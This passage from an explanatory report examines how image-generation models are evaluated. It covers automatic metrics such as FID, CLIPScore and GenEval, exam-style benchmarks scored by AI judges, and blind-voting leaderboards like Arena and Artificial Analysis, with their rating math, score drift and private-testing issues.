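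A few examples judged by someone who knows which model made each picture can't establish which model is better overall. They do show that a useful measure of "precise" editing would have to cover how often an edit damages something the user wanted to keep.

### Microsoft and Alibaba

Microsoft based its case for MAI-Image-2.6 in August on Arena results. *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (钟, 2026) reports that the model ranked second in text-to-image, behind GPT-Image-2, and that Microsoft put its gain over MAI-Image-2.5 at 79 points overall and 91 in text rendering. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, announced the ranking on social media.

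A leaderboard rank doesn't show how far apart models are. GPT-Image-2 had entered the leaderboard 242 points ahead of every other model, so a model could rank second and still lose most direct comparisons with it. Microsoft's 79-point gain is more informative, but it only shows improvement over Microsoft's own earlier model.

The text-rendering result needs more caution. According to 钟, a preview version of MAI-Image-2.6 came first with 1374 points and MAI-Image-2.5 second with 1284. That ranking would put GPT-Image-2 below 1284, although it led every Arena category in April. Either GPT-Image-2 fell a long way in four months, or the ranking covered only some models. Microsoft would also need to confirm that the released model is the same as the preview, which is the version Arena's voters judged.

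Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Alibaba published its weights, so people can run it on their own computers. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that it produces an image in under 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Its developers claim that it beats Nano Banana 2 on their internal benchmarks.

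Those 30 seconds are not comparable with the six seconds that OpenAI reports for Flare, which runs in a data center, or with the roughly four seconds that the design company Kittl gives for Nano Banana 2 Lite. But someone with that graphics card can check Alibaba's figure more easily than the other two, because the hardware is known and no company can change the model after release.

The quality claim is harder to check. Outsiders can generate images with Qwen-Image 2.1, but they can't repeat an internal benchmark without its prompts and scoring rules. If Alibaba wrote the prompts while developing the model, it may have tuned the model to do well on them, even unintentionally. A 7-billion-parameter model that beats Nano Banana 2 on one set of prompts may lose on another. In Google's June table, for example, Hunyuan v3 came first in stylization and last in general text-to-image.

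### How far image generators are undocumented

Google's June card has 130 ratings, covering all ten model versions on all 13 tasks, but people who read only launch posts could easily conclude that companies release image generators without measuring them. The complaint about missing scores is fair for OpenAI's September post. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra had more tests than Google's card but many more blanks.

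Criticism of these launches would be more accurate if it focused on method. Google's model cards contain plenty of results but too little information for anyone to repeat the tests. Microsoft cites Arena ratings produced outside the company, but it chooses which ones to highlight. Writers covering a launch should therefore check for a model card before reporting that the developer published no quality scores, and should name the developer rather than generalize about image models.

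## Automatic scores for generated images

Most of the ratings in Google's model cards came from people comparing pictures side by side, which is slow and expensive. Researchers have long tried to score images with software instead. Because a prompt has no single correct picture, each method measures something narrower than overall quality.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A tester runs both sets through Inception, an older image classifier, and takes from one of its last layers a list of numbers describing each picture. The tester then summarizes each set by its mean and its covariance, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them rise and fall together. The distance between the two summaries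 is:

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images, and m_w and C_w are the same for the real images. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term compares the spreads. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

If Inception gave only one number per picture, the FID formula would simplify to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. A lower FID is better. Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The means match, but the FID is 4 because the generated pictures are too much alike.

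Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) doesn't take the prompt into account, so matching 10,000 generated pictures with the wrong prompts would leave the score unchanged. It can't rate a single picture because it depends on the spread of a set of images. The score also depends on the real images used for comparison, so a generator that makes excellent watercolors will do badly against a set of photographs.

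FID was still a headline number in 2022. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 reported 10.39 on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and Google's paper on Imagen reported 7.27 the following month. Google's researchers also had people compare the pictures, partly because FID doesn't fully match how people judge quality.

### CLIPScore

CLIPScore does use the prompt. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both text and pictures into vectors (lists of numbers) and places a picture close to text that describes it. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

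CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine measures how closely the directions of the text vector c and the image vector v match. Multiplying by 2.5 only rescales the result, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the measure for judging captions of existing pictures, and testers of image generators later used it to judge how well generated pictures match their prompts.

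Its weakness is that a single vector has to represent the whole prompt. "Two red cups left of a dog" and "a red cup right of two dogs" mention the same things, so their vectors are probably close, and a picture of either would get about the same score against both prompts.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested how well CLIPScore matches human judgment, using 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. The researchers converted CLIPScore into a pass or fail, using the cutoff that agreed best with people on each kind of task. CLIPScore did well on single objects and colors. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 percentage points lower than that of the researchers' own test, and it was also clearly worse on positions.

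CLIPScore was hard to replace. Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that several newer methods built on vision-language models did not significantly beat it, particularly on hard errors that image generators make in practice. Those methods used vision-language models much weaker than current ones.

### GenEval, step by step

A checklist test splits the prompt into requirements and checks each one. GenEval does this with an object detector, a model that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. None of its 553 prompts combines a number, a color and a position, but its checks would apply to "two red cups left of a dog" like this:

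1. The detector looks for objects of 80 everyday kinds and attaches a confidence to each. The software normally keeps those above 0.3, but for counting it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to see too many copies of the same thing.
2. The software checks that there are exactly two cups and that there is a dog.
3. It crops the picture to each cup, paints the background gray, and has CLIP choose the best-fitting color from a list. Both cups must come out red.
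4. It compares the centers of the boxes. Each cup must be to the left of the dog by more than a minimum distance, which depends on the size of the boxes.
5. The picture passes if every check succeeds. One blue cup means a fail, the same result as for a blank picture, though the software does record which check failed.

Each step can go wrong on a correct picture. If the cups overlap, the detector may merge them into one. Background showing through a cup's handle can cause an error in the color check. The detector was also trained on photographs and is less accurate on clip art, so the test is biased against some styles.

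GenEval's scoring mistakes were tolerable in 2023. It agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and the annotators agreed with one another on 88%. The best model in the study got 61% of its images right, so there was plenty of room to measure progress.

### How far GenEval drifted

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with newer image generators. They collected more than 23,000 human judgments on pictures from eight models, seven of which are in this table:

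| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, 17.7 points too low. Papers on new models often report gains of only 2 or 3 points on this test. GenEval also ranked Google's model behind BAGEL and Qwen-Image, while people ranked it first. When the researchers used longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people gave each of the last four models in the table at least 94.8%, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

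The table probably understates the problem, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A test that wrongly fails ten pictures and wrongly passes ten others still gives the correct number of passes.

A smaller audit also suggests that GenEval now fails many good pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many bad pictures GenEval passes, and the new judgments came from a model rather than people.

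Developers can also train a model for the test. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes training an image model on prompts in GenEval's format, after checking that none matched the test prompts. Even without matching prompts, a model trained on thousands of short requests for a few objects may improve more on GenEval than on other tasks. The researchers also report results on GenEval 2, partly for this reason.

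GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms". An atom is an object, number, attribute or relation. Human raters judged that Qwen-Image got 85.3% of atoms right but got every atom right in only 35.8% of prompts, the best result of the eight models.

The automatic version of the test, Soft-TIFA, has a vision-language model answer one question per atom and averages the probabilities it gives to the right answers. Kamath and colleagues found that this separates correct from incorrect pictures better than earlier methods did, but the averages can still be high when a picture is wrong. Suppose a picture has the two red cups and the dog, but the cups are on the wrong side. A person would mark the prompt as failed, while the model might give 0.98 to four atoms and 0.05 to the position. The ordinary average is then 0.79, and the geometric average, which is more sensitive to low values,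 is still 0.54. On whole prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 by the geometric average and 31.0 by human count, so one model's automatic score isn't comparable with another's human score.

### Exams with an automatic judge

Object detectors can't check whether a diagram of a molecule is correct. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats image generation as a drawing exam and uses an automatic judge to mark it. Google's February model card listed this benchmark without a score.

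GenExam has 1,000 prompts in ten subjects, from chemistry to music. Each comes with a reference picture and, on average, 6.9 yes-or-no questions such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" GPT-5 looks at the generated picture and the reference, answers the questions, and grades spelling, logical consistency and readability from 0 to 2. The strict score is the percentage of pictures with every question right and full marks on all three grades. The relaxed score gives partial credit, with 70% of the weight on the questions.

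Nano Banana Pro had a strict score of 70.2%, against 42.5% for GPT-Image-1.5, and a relaxed score of 93.0%, against 81.5%. Its lead was about 28 points on the strict score but only 11.5 on the relaxed one, so a launch post could make the lead look large or small by choosing which score to report. Nano Banana Pro did much better in history (97.6%) than in mathematics (55.6%).

Five experts marked 250 pictures from GPT-Image-1 to check the judge, GPT-5. GPT-5 answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, and its relaxed scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the experts' overall ratings (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.16 for CLIPScore. The choice of judge matters a lot, because GPT-4o answered only 68.5% of the questions correctly, and random guessing would get 50%. Kamath and colleagues name several other image benchmarks that use GPT-4o.

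Even 88.5% accuracy is fairly low for the judge in a test that requires every answer to be right. If GPT-5 judged each question independently with that accuracy, a flawless picture with seven questions would pass them all only 43% of the time. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2%, so GPT-5 must either make fewer mistakes on good pictures or make most of its mistakes by accepting errors.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reduces such mistakes by giving the judge smaller tasks. One of its 801 prompts asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each die with a box and reads its number, and a short program counts the dice and adds the numbers. On 117 questions of this kind, the judge's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly and 91.5% of the time with the boxes and other guide lines.

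### Scores for current image generators

These are strict scores on both exams, in percent:

| Model | GenExam | GenOlympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | – | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | – | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | – | 12.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 74.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |

GPT-Image-2 scores higher than Nano Banana Pro on GenExam but less than half as high on GenOlympiad. The GenExam lead may be smaller than it looks, because Hu and colleagues quote GPT-Image-2's 74.6% without saying how it was averaged. If all ten subjects count equally, Nano Banana Pro's comparable score is 72.7%. The GenOlympiad gap is far too large to be chance on 801 prompts, but those prompts are deliberately extreme, so a model can fail most of them and still handle ordinary requests well.

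OpenAI published no quality score when it launched Images 2.5 in September. GenOlympiad, an outside evaluation, gives Sunburst, one of the two models in that release, a score of 14.9%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-Image-2. The gain is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro leads Sunburst by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, and Sunburst is slightly ahead on the relaxed score.

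GenOlympiad drops a task when the judge can't score the picture reliably, which happens more often with weaker models. If the dropped pictures are mostly bad, the table overstates how well those models perform.

The best score, 40.5%, came from GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't generate images. It drew in code, as in Willison's pelican test, though its pictures got lower marks for beauty. Much of GenOlympiad evidently tests whether a model can work out what should be in the picture. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, Sunburst's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a calculation, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but on spatial reasoning it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. A launch footnote should therefore mention prompt rewriting, just as it should mention the harness for a language model.

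### Editing and factual accuracy

A test of image editing needs to check both that the requested change was made and that the rest of the image stayed the same. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISEBench++, a set of 1,000 editing tasks that require some reasoning, such as working out what a scene will look like later. Two Gemini models judge whether the edit is right, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether the result looks plausible. Sunburst came first among 58 models and methods, with 56.6%. Recent models were good at preserving the original picture and had most of their difficulty with the reasoning.

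*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) uses small edits that are easier to verify, such as marking the midpoint of a line or filling in a shape. Nano Banana Pro made the right change in 53.0% of cases, and in 48.7% it also left the rest of the picture intact. So about one in twelve of its otherwise successful edits damaged something else. Scores varied by task, from 88.4% on five marking and filling tasks to 4.5% on copying.

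Models that judge edits also vary in quality. In *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect pictures from AI editing, five people rated the success of 300 edits and agreed with each other 82.1% of the time. Gemini matched the majority on 87.0% of the edits, and a Qwen model matched it on 71.9%. Splitting the Qwen model's task into four questions lowered its agreement to 56.5%. Smaller questions helped in GenOlympiad, so the benefit depends on the judge and on how the software combines its answers.

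*IGenBench* (2026) tests the factual accuracy of infographics by turning the data behind them into yes-or-no questions. The judge must answer no if anything is ambiguous or only partly right, so the test is stricter than one that gives partial credit.

*FAGER* (2026) proposes testing the judge by showing it a real reference picture and a generated one, then checking whether it scores the real one at least as high. The test counts ties as correct because generated pictures are sometimes accurate. But a judge that gave every picture the same score would then be right 100% of the time, so a good result is only a minimum requirement.

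### Do judges favor their own company's models?

A judge might prefer pictures from its own developer's image generator, but the clearest evidence of such favoritism comes from other kinds of output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studies judges that prefer picture captions written by themselves or by particular other models. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), which tests illustrated teaching material, GPT-5 scored its own work 20.6 points higher than Gemini did, and Gemini scored its own work 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. With only two judges, it is hard to tell how much of each gap comes from one judge favoring its own work and how much from the other scoring that work too low.

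The image tests above don't show an obvious pattern of judges favoring their own company's models. An OpenAI judge put Google's Nano Banana Pro far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 on GenExam, and Google judges put an OpenAI model first on RISEBench++. Gemini 2.5 Flash did put a Google model first on GenOlympiad, but GPT-5.6 gave the same answers as Gemini to 96.7% of a sample of the questions. *UniGenBench++* (2025) had GPT-5.6 both rebuild the test and judge the results. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the original, and the top three models stayed in the same order.

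Narrow factual questions probably leave little room for favoritism, but judgments of beauty leave more. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated the attractiveness of the GenOlympiad pictures out of 10, giving Sunburst 5.51, Nano Banana Pro 5.08 and Seedream 5.0 Pro 4.62. People may well agree with that order, but a reader would want to see human ratings before relying on it.

### HEIM and what came after

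*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023), or HEIM, was an early independent attempt by Stanford researchers at a comprehensive evaluation. It tested 26 models, all the recent ones the researchers could access as of July 2023, under the same conditions. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured image quality and how well images matched the prompt, often using FID or CLIPScore. HEIM also measured bias, toxicity and speed, among other things, and used human ratings alongside automatic ones.

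No single benchmark has clearly replaced HEIM. *DynEval* (2026) is also presented as holistic, but it covers only match with the prompt and image quality. UniGenBench++ splits prompt-following into 27 dimensions, and GenExam, GenOlympiad and RISEBench++ each test one kind of difficulty in depth. Together they are a much harder test of current models than HEIM was, but a reader who wants a broad picture of one image generator has to assemble it from several papers, which often test different versions of the generator.

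### What each method can show

| Method | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Whether a large set of pictures resembles a reference set in appearance and variety | Whether any picture matches its prompt |
| CLIPScore | Whether a picture has roughly the right subject | Whether numbers and positions are right |
| Object detection (GenEval) | Whether a weaker model gets simple objects, counts, colors and positions right | Which of the leading models is better |
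| One question per requirement (GenEval 2) | Which parts of a complex prompt a model tends to get wrong | How many prompts it gets entirely right, unless people do the marking |
| Exams with an automatic judge (GenExam, GenOlympiad) | Whether a model can draw correct diagrams or meet difficult constraints | How well it handles ordinary requests, or how much people like the pictures |
| Judged edits (RISEBench++) | Whether a model makes the right change and preserves the rest | Which of two closely matched models is better, if the judge makes many mistakes |

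## Blind-voting leaderboards for image generators

Automatic scores can show whether a picture follows its prompt, but they are poor evidence of which picture people prefer. Arena and Artificial Analysis ask people directly. They show a voter two pictures that different models made from the same prompt, and hide the models' names until the voter has picked one. They turn thousands of these choices into ratings, which developers often quote at launch.

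### Prompts and voters

On Arena, visitors write the prompts. They learn the models' names right after voting, and only votes made before then count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Common requests influence the overall rating more than rare ones because there are more of them. Since February 2026, Arena has filtered out noisy or vague prompts and published separate ratings for categories such as art and text rendering, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

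Artificial Analysis writes its own prompts, all in English. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sorts them by ten uses, such as advertising and architecture, and nine capabilities, such as lighting and human anatomy. Every use and every capability has equal weight in the overall rating. The voters are private evaluators whom the company has screened. They have to look at both pictures for a minimum time, and they see short hints about what to check.

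| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Visitors to the site | Artificial Analysis |
| Who votes | Visitors to the site | Screened private evaluators |
| What voters see | Two unnamed pictures | Two unnamed pictures and hints |
| What counts most | Whatever people ask for most | All uses and capabilities equally |
| Setting for GPT-Image-2 | Medium quality | High quality |

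The hints probably help voters catch mistakes, such as a wrong number of objects. They also make the vote less like an ordinary choice between two pictures, because people who make pictures for themselves don't get hints.

Each month, Artificial Analysis retires prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance would predict. This keeps the test informative, but it may exaggerate the differences between models. Suppose the better of two models wins 60% of votes on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 55%, or a lead of 35 points. If the company retired all the evenly split prompts, the model's lead in new votes would be 70 points.

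### From votes to ratings

Both organizations use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each image generator one rating and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the gap between two ratings:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A rating gap of zero means a 50% win rate, 100 points means 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. Software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. It uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. In the Elo system for chess, by contrast, a player's rating changes after each game. People often call both kinds of rating Elo scores.

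Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the win rates unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis fixes it by setting one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000. A percentage of a rating therefore has no meaning. Arena (2026) describes Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model at text rendering, as having 85% of the leader's score, but the gap is about 220 points, so the leader would win nearly four in five votes against it. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* claims the best "price-per-Elo performance in the world", but a different zero point could put a different model first.

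A single rating per model also can't capture every matchup, so adding a new model can change the gap between two older ones. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. Then model C joins the leaderboard. Voters prefer B to C 64% of the time but are evenly split between A and C, perhaps because C is good at the pictures on which A is weak. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings put A only 33 points above B, even though voters still prefer A to B 64% of the time.

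### Small leads

Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 are a useful test case, because several organizations have compared them:

| Comparison | Nano Banana 2's lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, soon after launch | 32 | 54.6% |
| Arena, June 2026 | 27 | 53.9% |
| Artificial Analysis, soon after launch | 4 | 50.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | −10 | 48.6% |
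| Artificial Analysis, late September 2026 | 19 | 52.7% |
| Google, default settings | 26 | 53.7% |
| Google, thinking and search on | 32 | 54.6% |

Google doesn't specify the rating scale in its model card, so the win rates in the last two rows assume the usual 400-point scale. Arena's June page lists developers but not models, so the figure here assumes that these two models are Google's top entry and OpenAI's second.

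Even with the largest lead in the table, voters would prefer Nano Banana 2's picture only about 11 times in 20. A launch post could truthfully put either model ahead, depending on the leaderboard and the month. The two are close enough that most buyers should choose by price, speed or performance on their own kind of picture.

### Why GPT-Image-2 lost 128 points

GPT-Image-2 had a much larger lead when OpenAI released it in April 2026. Arena rated it 1512 in text-to-image, 242 points above Nano Banana 2 with web search (a win rate of about 80%), and called this the largest gap it had seen.

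Arena reported that OpenAI's top model had a score of 1384 ± 6 after 44,141 votes as of June 3. Two days later, its score was 1385. The figure of 1381 on a vendor's page in September is consistent with these scores.

Nano Banana 2 had 1270 points when GPT-Image-2 came out, and Google's best model had 1269 in June, so the fall wasn't a shift of the whole scale. By then, OpenAI's lead over Google had shrunk to 115 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 66%.

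Chance can't explain a drop this large either. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. With 1,000 votes and a win rate of 80%, the standard error of the rating is about 14 points, and the drop was nine times that.

The most likely explanation is that the launch score came from only some of Arena's users. Arena implies this in its changelog, which records that it updated the score on May 5 to reflect "performance across Arena's full user base". It doesn't say which users the launch score covered. People who rush to try a new model may give it the kinds of prompts it has improved on most, such as long passages of text. The quality setting was medium both times, so it isn't the cause.

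GPT Image 1.5's rating fell less. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) listed OpenAI's new top model at 1264 ± 7 after 8,871 votes. By January 9, it was at 1243 ± 5 after 30,369 votes, according to LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026). If the rating is roughly an average over votes, the later votes alone would put the model at about 1234, 30 points below its first score. Its lead over Google's best model fell from 29 points to 7.

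These two cases are a good reason to check a first-week rating again a month later and to give its date when citing it, though they don't prove that launch scores are usually too high.

### When the scale moves instead

GPT Image 2's score also fell on Artificial Analysis, but here mostly because the scale changed. It dropped 168 points, from 1339 in the June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* to 1171 in the late September version. GPT Image 1.5 fell almost as far, from 1265 to 1105, so GPT Image 2's lead over it shrank only from 74 points to 66.

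In June, Artificial Analysis based its ranking on votes by users of its public image arena. It now counts only votes by its private evaluators on a new set of prompts. Some models fell far between June and September, including HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, from third place to 28th, and the agentic version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3, from fifth to 48th. New competition doesn't explain all of HiDream's fall, because 13 of the 27 models above it in September had come out before June.

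Arena had ranked Cosmos3 low all along, with its two NVIDIA entries 49th and 54th out of 70 on June 5. The new method brought Artificial Analysis's ranking of the model closer to Arena's, which is some evidence that the old ranking was wrong. Arena was running Cosmos3 through an outside host at the time and switched to NVIDIA's own service in August, so the low June scores may partly reflect the host.

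The two organizations still disagree about how far GPT-Image-2 leads Nano Banana 2:

| Comparison | GPT-Image-2's quality setting | Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, April 2026 | Medium | 242 | 80% |
| Arena, June 2026 | Medium | 115 | 66% |
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | High | 84 | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, late September 2026 | High | 47 | 57% |
| Google's model card, June 2026 | Low | 42 | 56% |

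Google found a 42-point lead with the low quality setting, and Artificial Analysis found nearly the same lead with the high setting. Arena's 242-point lead in April is therefore the outlier, and differences in prompts and voters probably explain it more than the quality setting does.

### One model, several ranks

A model's rank depends on the leaderboard. Krea 3 Ultra, an image model that joined Arena's two editing leaderboards in October 2026, ranked fifth on one leaderboard, fourth on another and eighth on a third. The three leaderboards separately measure how well a model changes one picture, combines several pictures and makes a new one from text, and a model can be better at one of these than another.

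Ranks also go out of date quickly. On November 16, Krea 3 Ultra was seventh on Arena's leaderboard for edits that use several input images, with 1431 points. It would have been fifth without GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and MAI-Image-2.7, which had both joined in the previous three weeks. Krea 3 Ultra was one point behind Nano Banana 2.1, so a few more votes could move it up a place.

Microsoft AI put MAI-Image-2.6's rank in the title of its announcement, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). Microsoft later reported that the model ranked second in text-to-image and first in editing on Artificial Analysis. By late September, Artificial Analysis ranked it fifth in text-to-image, behind three OpenAI models and one from SpaceXAI.

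The text-rendering ranking that 钟 reported in August, which had the preview version of MAI-Image-2.6 in first place, almost certainly left out OpenAI's models. On November 29, Arena's category pages listed GPT-Image-2 at 1425 in text rendering and MAI-Image-2.6 at 1364.

Category rankings can show a weakness that an overall score doesn't. On the same day, Nano Banana 2.1 ranked ninth in text rendering and 13th in art, while ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 ranked 12th in text rendering and ninth in art. A company that makes posters and one that makes illustrations might reasonably choose different models.

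Newer versions don't always score higher. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, promising "greater precision" when refining pictures. Twelve days later, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst scored 1481 on Arena's leaderboard for editing a single image, while the previous version scored 1519. That gap means voters would prefer the older model's edits about 55% of the time. Arena ran the new model at medium quality and doesn't list a setting for the old one, so a higher setting might change the order.

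Settings also affect price. Artificial Analysis lists GPT Image 2 at high quality for 21 cents per picture, while the median cost on Arena at medium quality is about 4 cents. A buyer who combines the Artificial Analysis rating with the Arena price would underestimate the cost of pictures at the rated quality.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena results, warns readers not to compare scores across leaderboards and to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties. Arena gives each model a range of plausible ranks for the same reason. On June 3, a model from Reve scored 1280 ± 11 and Google's best scored 1269 ± 4, and both had a range of second to third.

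### Testing in private and publishing the best

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) describes one called "mona-lisa-1", which appeared in August. Users found a watermark linked to OpenAI in some of its pictures and guessed it was GPT Image 2.5, which came out the next month. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI testing new "Aurora" GPT-Image model on Arena* (2026) reported that three versions of another OpenAI model had appeared in blind tests. Neither article establishes which versions became products.

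The watermark also weakens the blind test, because a voter who checks a picture for it before voting can find out who made the model. This probably affects few votes, since most people have no reason to check.

A bigger concern is that a developer can test many versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a study of Arena's text leaderboard, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Training on such data could improve a model's performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112% in relative terms. Willison had known that developers could preview models on Arena, but the scale of the testing surprised him.

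Publishing the best of several scores adds points through luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each gets 1,000 votes. The standard error of each rating is about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. If that version then gets 9,000 new votes and Arena counts all 10,000, the advantage shrinks to about 2 points.

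In practice the versions aren't equally good, and choosing the one people like best is a sensible way to develop a product. But it's a problem when a developer tunes a version to Arena's voters. New votes from the same kind of people won't remove the advantage this gives, because the new voters have the same tastes as the earlier ones.

For example, the version of Meta's Llama 4 that did well on Arena in April 2025 was not the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the tested version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, added the released version to the leaderboard, and changed its rules.

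Arena had allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models since March 2024, under a policy published by its founding group, LMSYS (2024). In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena called some of the paper's recommendations constructive. It promised to state openly that all developers may test several versions, and to mark retired models. It also argued that the bias from picking the best version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. The calculation above supports this only for the part of the bias that comes from luck, not the part that comes from tuning.

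In September 2025, Arena began to mark a score as preliminary if the votes came from before the model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 30, 2026, keeps that rule. Its other main points are:

- Any developer may test several unreleased versions, within the limits of Arena's system.
- A private test usually runs until the model has at least 1,000 votes, but the developer can withdraw it earlier.
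- Arena gives the results to the developer and removes the model.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.
- If a developer opens a model to Arena's users before its general release, it has to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical.

These rules deal fairly well with swapped models and lucky early scores. But they don't require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tested, so a reader of a launch post can't tell whether an Arena score belongs to the only version tested or to the best of thirty versions.

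### Who pays

Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. According to Sacra's *Design Arena From Ranking to Diagnostics*, they buy analytics on prompts, votes and model behavior. Developers that test unreleased models also get conversation data to help improve those models. A large developer can therefore learn more about Arena's voters than a small one that tests a single model.

Critics of Arena most want to limit private testing, but Arena has a commercial reason to keep it attractive to developers. This doesn't mean that developers can buy a rank. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

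Artificial Analysis also has paying customers. It says it accepts no payment from providers for a listing or a favorable result. Outsiders can't rerun its vote, however, because the evaluators are private.

Design Arena collects the same kind of side-by-side votes on design work. Sacra's analysts think it could also sell diagnostics, as Arena does, because developers can see from a ranking which model won but not whether the loser failed on layout, taste or following instructions. Other readers of these leaderboards can't see that either.

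### Who votes

There is little public evidence about the voters. Arena describes them as a "diverse global community" of enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users, but gives no figures for age, country or occupation. In November 2025, Arena classed only 5.5% of prompts on its text leaderboard as expert-level. If image prompts are similar, professional designers' requests have little weight in the overall rating.

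GPT-Image-2 provides more direct evidence that the choice of voters affects scores. Its score at the same setting fell by more than 100 points after Arena began to count votes from its full user base.

Some votes are also careless. Arena removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. It has also found that voters in one type of battle favor the model on the left. It corrects for this left-side bias on its text leaderboard and several others, but the changelog doesn't list the image leaderboards among them. If models are placed on the left or right at random, the bias mostly adds noise and makes models look slightly more alike.

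Artificial Analysis has changed who votes over time. Its 2024 leaderboard used more than 45,000 preferences, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, and *Image Generators in the Arena* describes the judges as the general public. The current evaluators are screened, but the company doesn't report how many there are, where they live or what they do. It warns that its confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat several votes by one person as independent.

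### What votes miss

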